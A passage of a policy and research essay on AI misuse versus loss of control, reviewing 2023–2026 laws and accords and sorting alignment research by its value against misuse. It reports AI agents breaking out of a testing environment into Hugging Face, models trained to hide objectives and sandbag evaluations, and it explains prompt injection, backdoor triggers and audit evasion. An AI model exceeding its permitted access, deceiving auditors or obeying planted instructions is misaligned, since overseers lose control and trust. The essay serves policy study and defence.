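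| UK institute's new name (February 2025) | Focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse | No new request |
| US center's new name (June 2025) | Tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks | No request |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Assessment and reduction of risks from weapons, hacking and manipulation | The same |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Tests for weapons and hacking risks, DNA screening | Research on understanding and controlling AI |
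| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Published safety plans, audits, reports of weight theft, emergency orders | The same, plus reports of lost control and of models that deceive their developers |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary controls and audits for cyber, biological and chemical threats | Voluntary controls to stop models from hacking in unintended ways |
| US-China dialogue (from September 2026) | Shared testing practices, a channel for reporting incidents | The same, plus keeping human judgment in control |
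| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Government tests before companies use or release a model | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, required human oversight, liability for unintended actions |

### Both kinds of risk in 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

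Evasion of human control was one of three risks in the 2023 US executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but it accounted for a much smaller share of what the order required. Companies training the largest models had to tell the government how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. The order also led to rules on DNA screening and cloud customers, which were aimed at misuse. A misuse-only version of the order could have dropped the clause on evading control and the self-copying tests and kept nearly everything else.

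Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration is not binding, and it treats the two risks alike mainly because it commits its signatories to so little on either.

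At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below them. Each company decides which risks its thresholds cover, so a company that considered loss of control unrealistic could leave it out and still keep its promise.

Ministers at the Seoul summit were more specific in a separate statement. They named help for terrorists and other non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and also an AI's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. The capability is a concern even if misuse is the only catastrophic risk, because a criminal could order an obedient AI to deceive its overseers. However, the misuse-only model rules out a propensity to evade oversight without being told to.

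### The change of emphasis in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. This ended the reporting duties on biological weapons and hacking as well as those on self-replication, so it is evidence of hostility to regulation and doesn't show much about which risk the new administration took seriously.

The next month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government said the name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them, but he also said the institute's work wouldn't change.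 In July the institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which it would have little reason to do if it believed misuse were the only catastrophic risk.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI, which also count as misuse. His statement comes closer to the misuse-only view than any other official text.

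The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, was mostly about building AI faster, and it encouraged open-weight models. It told agencies to test whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. It also proposed a military research program on interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and on controlling AI systems. The plan's stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, and it didn't mention a catastrophe. Much of this is alignment research, though the plan didn't call it that, which shows that a government can want more reliable AI without fearing that AI will rebel.

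In the same month, the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, agreeing to assess loss of control for European regulators just after the US government had left it off CAISI's list.

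### The FRONTIER Act

In the first half of 2026, American policy still did little to address loss of control. In March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework on protecting children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In June Trump set up the voluntary review of new models, apparently in response to their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order restricting Anthropic's models that month followed a jailbreak, another misuse problem.

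The FRONTIER Act covers both misuse and misalignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in the California and Illinois laws, but adds help with cyber weapons. The clause on models that evade control is mostly about misalignment. The clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight could apply to either risk, since the model might be pursuing its own aim or following the instructions of a criminal who left it to run unsupervised. A regulator wouldn't have to find out which before acting, which helps when investigators may need months to tell.

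If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, much of the bill would remain useful. It would require large developers to publish a safety plan that covers the security of their weights, and to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have to assess a model before using it internally, which could reveal some misuse by the company's own leaders. Any developer of a frontier model would have to report unauthorized access to its weights even if nobody was hurt, which the California and Illinois laws don't require. There would be no reason to require reports of loss of control, or of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

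The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to let a licensed verifier assess them continuously and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a model could pass without a safeguard that is well worth its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $10 billion in benefits and has a 0.5 percent chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes, even if a $100 million filter could have halved that harm.

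The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the bill's strongest power, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for renewable periods of 90 days on a final one. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order, and the developer could challenge it in court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. If this had been law in June 2026, Lutnick would have found it much harder to take Fable 5 away from everyone with an unexplained export-control letter, unless he claimed a reason other than catastrophic risk.

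As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risk. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### Whether the agents' unauthorized actions changed the framing

The printed text of the FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have been the main reason for the Act's evasion clause. California's 2025 law already had such a clause, according to JD Supra's summary, and Biden's 2023 order had a similar one.

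The breach gave legislators a new argument for rules they had already drafted. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin cited a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents shouldn't stay secret. A month later, her Democratic colleague Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the bill, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

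Laws for this kind of incident are hard to write. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

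The Trump administration's language changed most clearly in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. CAISI's June 2025 instructions had mentioned neither alignment nor unintended hacking. An internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee are to check that the controls work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

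The accord is voluntary and sets no testing method or penalty, though the signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves, according to Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The administration has since put some pressure behind the accord. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, and by early December the administration had told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues.

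The talks with China also cover both risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share testing practices, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. An incident channel is useful whether a terrorist or a runaway agent caused the incident, because each government will first want to know whether the other was responsible.

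After Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put that in writing.

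The proposals in Congress changed most. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It would also leave stricter state laws in place and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

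Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, the reverse of misuse cases in which a developer blames the criminal. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. A third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

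The agents' actions have therefore changed American proposals considerably, but mostly by returning them to the two-part framing of 2023 and adding stronger powers. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these bills.

### Why governments put misuse first

Officials may believe that misuse is the larger danger. The strongest evidence for this comes from Washington in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. In August, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. But both were dismissing alarm about AI in general. This explanation fits the British and European texts poorly, since Britain kept funding alignment research and the EU kept loss of control on its list of risks.

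Another explanation is that misuse is easier to demonstrate. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" directly supports this. AISI can report how many steps of a simulated network attack a model completes, while until 2026 the evidence of AI evading control came almost entirely from laboratory tests. The accord's line on unintended hacking, which followed real break-ins, also fits. Biology fits less well, because biological threats have stayed on every American list even though the Active Site trial found no clear benefit to novices from AI. Officials seem to accept weaker evidence for a danger they can already picture.

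Governments also already have agencies that deal with misuse. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, the physician John Joyce, asked at a December 2025 hearing on AI and biology whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were still adequate. The Home Office already dealt with crime, and the Commerce Department could apply export rules to Anthropic three days after a release. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act needs a new under secretary and a new profession of licensed verifiers. This is probably the best explanation of why governments acted on misuse first, though it has limits, because an existing agency can also take on loss of control if Congress tells it to. Lieu's bill, for example, gives the shutdown power to Homeland Security.

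The political appeal explanation has two versions. First, Toner suspects that terrorism is a more respectable worry than an AI takeover. Second, officials in 2025 had reason to prefer the word "security" to "safety", because the Trump administration associated "safety" with censorship and red tape. Lutnick's complaint and the British promise to stay out of free speech both support the second version, which explains the new names better than any change in the work does.

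Voters are a less likely cause, since public opinion now, if anything, favors rules on loss of control. In September 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and AP reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's midterm elections in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure mixes fear of AI with anger about electricity bills.

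Congress is still more likely to act on misuse. Wiblin expects it would be very hard to get a strong AI bill the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto by Trump, but he thinks narrower measures could get 70 or more. His leading example is requiring companies to prevent China from stealing their model weights.

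## Sorting alignment research by its value against misuse

A government that accepted the misuse-only view would spend its research money differently, because some of the alignment research that governments now fund would have no purpose if AI always obeyed. Much of it would still be useful, because alignment research includes checking what AI systems will do, and many of those checks also catch harm that a person intends.

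### A test for each agenda

Three questions sort most of the research:

1. What failure does the research address?
2. Could a person cause that failure on purpose?
3. If the user is the danger, would success help or hurt?

It matters whether a person could cause the failure, because the misuse-only model rules out failures that arise by themselves but not failures that somebody arranges, such as when an engineer trains an AI to mislead its developers. It also matters whether success would help against misuse, because not all safety research does. For example, a method that makes an AI follow long instructions without mistakes helps a ransomware gang as much as it helps a hospital.

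| Research agenda | Failure it addresses | Could a person cause it on purpose? | Effect of success if the user is the danger | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to jailbreaks | A model does what its safeguards forbid | Yes | Helps | Nearly all |
| Robustness to planted instructions | A model obeys text that an outsider hid in an email or web page | Yes | Helps, though the user is usually the victim | Nearly all |
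| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A developer releases a model without knowing what harm it could assist | Yes, by training the model to fail the tests | Helps | Nearly all |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | A model can teach people to make weapons | Yes, by asking it to | Helps | Nearly all |
| Rules about whose instructions a model follows | A model obeys the wrong person | Yes | Helps, but gives the developer more power | Most |
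| Interpretability | Nobody can tell what a model is doing internally | Yes, by planting hidden behavior | Helps | Part |
| Reading a model's reasoning | A model works toward harm that its answers don't reveal | Yes, by giving it a harmful project | Helps until users learn to disguise the project | Part |
| Oversight of work too hard for people to check | People approve bad work that they can't judge | Yes, by ordering sabotage | Helps and hurts | Part |
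| Study of AI scheming | An AI hides aims of its own | Only by planting them | Helps a little | Little |
| Corrigibility | An AI resists correction or shutdown | Yes, by training it to resist | Can hurt | Little |
| Theory of goal-directed agents | An AI pursues its goals in ways nobody foresaw | Hardly | Makes little difference | Very little |

The last column is a rough judgment, since most agendas include projects that would survive and others that would not.

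### Agendas that keep their value

Research on jailbreaks is clearly valuable against misuse, because people jailbreak models deliberately. A common defense is adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker tries to break the model and the developer trains the model to resist. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this protects a model only against attacks about as good as the simulated ones. Slightly different attacks often still work. A funder who worried only about misuse would therefore pay for better simulated attackers as well as better defenses.

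Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads, works because the model receives that material and its real instructions as the same kind of text. For example, if a thief sends an email with a hidden instruction to pay an invoice, an assistant that can send money may pay it after reading the email, even though the user never asked it to. Developers tell their models to ignore such instructions, but it is hard to make a model consistently rank one source of instructions above another.

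A stronger defense works outside the model. The system labels each piece of information by how trustworthy its source is, and the model's output gets the lowest label among the pieces that influenced it. The payment request would carry the label of the stranger's email, and the banking software would reject it however persuasive the email was. Siddiqui and colleagues say that such systems can sometimes offer guarantees, which training alone can't. But the labels have to be right, and working out which pieces influenced an answer can take more computation than producing the answer.

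Developers can use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to identify which models need protection, but a model can fail a test and still have the ability. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which hides it, from removing it. They find that current benchmarks often miss abilities that a jailbreak or a little more training would bring back. No existing test can certify that an ability is gone.

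The same distinction explains why removing dangerous knowledge is worth more than teaching a model to refuse. Filtering the training data has held up well in small models, but the developer has to find nearly all the relevant texts and pay for another training run if too many slip through. The better a model reasons, the more likely it is to work out the missing knowledge from the harmless facts that remain.

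Models are usually meant to give priority to instructions from the developer, then the business that built a product on the model, then the user, and last any text the model comes across. A model that follows this ranking more strictly is harder for a user to talk out of the developer's rules. But this doesn't stop the developer's chief executive from misusing the model, and it could make the model more useful for that purpose. Research on AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone, including its owner, avoids part of this problem.

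### Agendas that keep part of their value

Interpretability research helps against misuse when it produces ways to detect harmful requests with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which use the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look much like those of defenders and ordinary programmers. The probes needed little compute, but those trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. That is a serious weakness for detecting hacking, since an agent that works on software may read a whole project before it acts. Anthropic's newer filters also use a probe to check every conversation, so better probes would be useful to more than one company.

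Other interpretability research studies how models represent goals, in case a model forms goals that nobody gave it. This work would lose its main purpose, although its methods could still help find goals that somebody planted.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A monitor that reads these steps can detect a purpose that the answers don't show, for example when an agent writes several harmless-looking scripts but reveals in its reasoning that together they will lock a hospital's files. An obedient model would have no reason of its own to disguise its reasoning, but a user could tell it to. Siddiqui and colleagues call this kind of monitoring fragile. They also cite an argument that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to solve a hard problem than when it explains a decision afterwards. If so, monitoring should work best on long, difficult projects,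 which include most of the dangerous ones.

Some alignment research looks for ways a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI on work that is too hard for people to check. In one method, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If AI never sabotaged work on its own initiative, this research would mainly help find sabotage that a person had ordered, such as a flaw hidden in thousands of lines of code. It could also help reviewers decide whether an expert's toxin research has a peaceful purpose.

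But the same methods could help an attacker. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave novices incorrect laboratory advice, and novices can't easily tell good advice from bad. A reliable way for people without expertise to check an expert's work would also let a terrorist identify the bad advice.

Control research develops checks that should hold even if an AI tries to defeat them. It remains valuable wherever the same checks would also stop a person from misusing the AI.

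### Finding objectives that people planted

Researchers testing whether they can catch a deceptive AI usually train one to deceive, because they need to know the right answer to score the result. A saboteur planting a hidden objective in a model would do much the same thing. These experiments are therefore better evidence about planted objectives than about the spontaneous ones that many of the researchers worry about, so much deception research would still be useful if misuse were the only danger.

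In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this, then tested whether human auditors could find the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate, and nobody can repeat the exercise with auditors who already know the answer.

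AuditBench was an attempt to measure auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them Anthropic fellows or staff, built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained one of 14 hidden behaviors into each. The behaviors included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behavior, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using a different method for each model in a pair.

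An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator ran 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
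| Records of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Some of the tools made the investigator less effective. Models that the honesty tool had altered often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models, but the varied prompts helped more. In one set of models that quietly argued against AI regulation, ordinary conversation exposed the behavior in one of 16 runs. A tool that splits internal activity into recognizable concepts exposed it in eight, and two of the prompting tools exposed it in 15.

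The method used to plant the behavior mattered most. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behavior from example conversations and then had the stricter training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A competent saboteur would choose the method that is hardest to detect, so the 22.2 percent figure is the better guide to what an auditor would face.

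Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged gradually, because brief extra training leaves recognizable traces. This matters less if someone altered a finished model, but it remains a problem if an insider planted the objective during the main training, when there is much more to search.

False alarms are another difficulty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that a small model with no planted loyalty still gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70 percent of the time. An auditor who uses extreme enough prompts may get a suspicious answer from a model with no secret loyalty, so an accusation that a company's model secretly serves its chief executive would need better evidence.

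Planted objectives also affect tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company that wanted permission to release a model could train it to do badly on the tests. In another 2025 experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only question the models from outside couldn't identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

Backdoors are somewhat easier to find when a fixed phrase sets them off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. If the Microsoft scanner had that false alarm rate and a government used it on 1,000 models,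 ten of them with backdoors, it would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 99 clean models.

The scanner may also miss backdoors that depend on context, or ones whose maker trained the model not to react to phrases close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that finds the general area of a trigger without setting it off. One test model dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method didn't find the lines, but it identified a group of prompts about playing an old-fashioned character to get around the rules, which could give an investigator a starting point.

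A developer who can detect a backdoor can't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, studied models that changed from English to French or German when a trigger appeared in their input. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but suppressing them rarely stopped the change of language. A smaller set of features elsewhere in the model did control it. The models were small and the behavior harmless, so it is unclear how well these results would apply to a model that hides a political loyalty.

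Other methods can work without knowledge of the trigger. In experiments on deliberately backdoored models, simple probes scored imminent misbehavior higher than normal behavior more than 99 percent of the time, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove such backdoors, but a more specialized form of training has reduced them. These results are among the most useful in alignment research for a government that buys AI for its army.

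### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become harmful in ways its trainer didn't choose. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported their accidental discovery that a model they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Their main test set had only eight questions, but other researchers have since produced the effect in many models with other kinds of data.

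*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil personality. They trained six models on four kinds of harmful data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions from real users. Before the training, they measured how close the original model's internal representation of each question was to its representation of the training data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. An AI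 judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's.

Li and colleagues also compared training data with the same content, such as bad medical advice, written as advice and as computer code. The code versions caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict which answers would go wrong after it.

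Under the misuse-only model, this effect can't cause a catastrophe by accident, because an AI turns harmful only if somebody wants it to. But a customer could cause it deliberately, since several AI companies let customers train models on their own data. The customer could upload careless-looking programs that no filter for harmful content would stop, hoping to get back a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

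The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this would be a poor method of attack. The effect fades on questions far from the training data, and disguising that data as code weakens it. Making a model nastier also doesn't make it more knowledgeable, so someone who wanted help with a pathogen would do better to train a model on biology directly. Companies that offer such training could still use the research's predictions to decide where to test a customer's new model, but the research wouldn't be a priority.

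### Agendas that lose most of their value

The study of scheming concerns AI systems that hide their real aims from their developers so they can pursue them later. Researchers want to know whether ordinary training can produce such aims, whether a model would pretend to share its developers' values to avoid further training, and how early the signs appear. If AI had no aims of its own, these questions would already be settled, and most of this research, apart from the work on planted objectives, would lose its purpose.

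Corrigibility means that an AI accepts correction and lets people shut it down. In a misuse-only world, an order to stop always works, so developers who want a corrigible model would already have one. A criminal might build an agent that copies itself and evades shutdown, but he wouldn't use a method that makes it easier to shut down. Corrigibility could do harm if a thief or a dictator controlled the model, because a model that accepts every correction would also let them remove its refusals.

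Theorists of goal-directed agents try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, and to work out how such a system would behave, such as whether it would seek resources whatever its goal. Some of this work might help predict what an agent would do with a harmful order. But the developer of ChaosGPT didn't need any such theory to order it to destroy humanity, and the people trying to stop him would have learned more from testing what it could do.

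### Whether better obedience is harmful

Much alignment research makes AI better at doing what people ask. If the people asking are the danger, this could make matters worse. The state hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 had to check its work because it sometimes invented passwords, which slowed them down. If an AI carries out each step of a 20-step attack correctly 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack without a mistake 12 percent of the time. If better training raises the figure for each step to 98 percent, it does so 67 percent of the time. Attackers can correct some mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller, but unreliability gives some protection.

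Safeguards against misuse also depend on obedience. A model refuses to help with a weapon because its developer trained it to, and better ways of training it to follow the developer's rules make it harder to jailbreak. Reliability also helps defenders, since a model that patches software correctly 98 percent of the time leaves less work for volunteers. Largely the same methods make a model follow its user and its developer, so a funder can't easily support one kind of obedience without the other.

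Siddiqui and colleagues propose treating capability control as a goal separate from alignment. They argue that alignment depends on context. Answering a question about poisons may be fine in a toxicology course but wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as education. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal. Developers could enforce these limits by filtering the training data, changing the model, and adding filters and permissions around it.

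A perfectly aligned model could still need separate limits against misuse. It would follow its developer's instruction not to help criminals, but as with the phishing email, it may not have the information to identify a request as criminal, and better obedience doesn't provide that information.

Another objection is that dangerous knowledge in a large model is too entangled with useful knowledge for anyone to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to recover would stop most attackers, who have limited resources. Like most safeguards, this would probably stop amateurs but not states.

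The more serious drawback is that absolute limits also restrict legitimate users. A limit that holds in every context applies even to a vaccine researcher with verified credentials, so it conflicts with tiered access. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect, but haven't measured, that most of the performance loss blamed on alignment comes from capability control, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. If they are right, absolute limits make sense only for a narrow set of instructions that almost nobody needs from a general-purpose model, with vetting for everything else.

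Removing knowledge is also harder for a company's leaders to reverse than a filter, an advantage that Siddiqui and colleagues don't discuss. A chief executive can order the company to switch off a filter, but to get a model to explain something it never learned, the company would first have to train it again, which takes time and involves other people.

The argument about obedience matters less to a funder than it seems, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. A charity's money would add little to this work, and withholding it would hardly slow the work. Customers have less reason to pay for a model that knows less biology, so capability control needs outside money more.

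### Two lists of priorities from 2026

More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries contributed to a consensus on AI safety research that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They identified three critical needs: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding ways to test and oversee AI that resists control. The first two would remain almost unchanged if misuse were the only catastrophic risk. To address misuse, they want filters for training data, screening of DNA orders, faster repair of software, and studies of how much AI helps attackers.

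They also made society's resilience a main area of research, alongside assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. They did so because prevention was falling short, and cited a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products.

The Singapore participants put much more weight on loss of control than a misuse-only view would. They want tests that still work when a model can recognize them, and ways to verify the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. But they share some of the doubts in the sorting table. They are unsure that interpretability does better than simpler methods, as the AuditBench results also suggest, and they warn that research on overseeing very capable AI can help build more capable AI.

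The other list, by Gekker and colleagues, comes from people who work on AI security. The researchers interviewed senior experts, then had 14 workshop participants score the importance of possible priorities. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. A national policy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked as most important, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, and rules about what AI agents may do. The most cost-effective priorities were a public collection of security tools and guidance, standards for testing AI systems with simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents.

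The two rankings contain 18 different priorities, and only one, studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on, is mainly about AI acting against its owners. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness and wasn't among the ten most important. It would still have some value if misuse were the only catastrophic risk, because an outsider could hijack an agent and turn it against its host. The experts were asked about security rather than safety in general, so the rankings are weak evidence that they consider misalignment unimportant.

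Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, and another cofounded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclosed these ties, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. But standards for simulated attacks, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, could enlarge Irregular's market. This concern applies less to sharing information about incidents, which made both lists.

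## Choosing measures that still work if AI does not obey

A funder can choose between measures using only a rough estimate of how likely the misuse-only model is to be right, and of how much each measure would be worth if the model is right and if it is wrong. It doesn't have to settle first whether AI will always obey.

Suppose that vetting the customers of a virology model is worth 10 if misuse is the only catastrophic danger and nothing if the danger is misalignment. Securing model weights is worth 6 in both cases. The values are invented. If p is the chance that misuse is the sole danger:

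value of vetting = 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

value of weight security = 6 × p + 6 × (1 − p) = 6

Vetting is the better choice only if p is above 60 percent. Its value is 7 against 6 for the alternative when p is 70 percent, and 5 against 6 when p is 50 percent, so a funder whose estimate of p is close to 60 percent loses little by choosing wrongly.

Terrorists would still be a danger if AI disobeyed, but the 60 percent figure leaves them out of that case. If both dangers exist there, vetting is still worth 10, while weight security is worth 12 (6 against thieves and 6 against the AI). Vetting is then the better choice whenever p is above one third. Before using such a threshold, a funder should check whether the estimates behind it include misuse in the case where AI disobeys.

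The funder can also split the money between both measures. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a measure earns its full value and the second earns half. With p at 70 percent and $2 million to spend, spending it all on vetting yields 7 + 3.5 = 10.5, while splitting it evenly yields 7 + 6 = 13. Even someone fairly confident in the misuse-only model should usually fund some protection in case the model is wrong.

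### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

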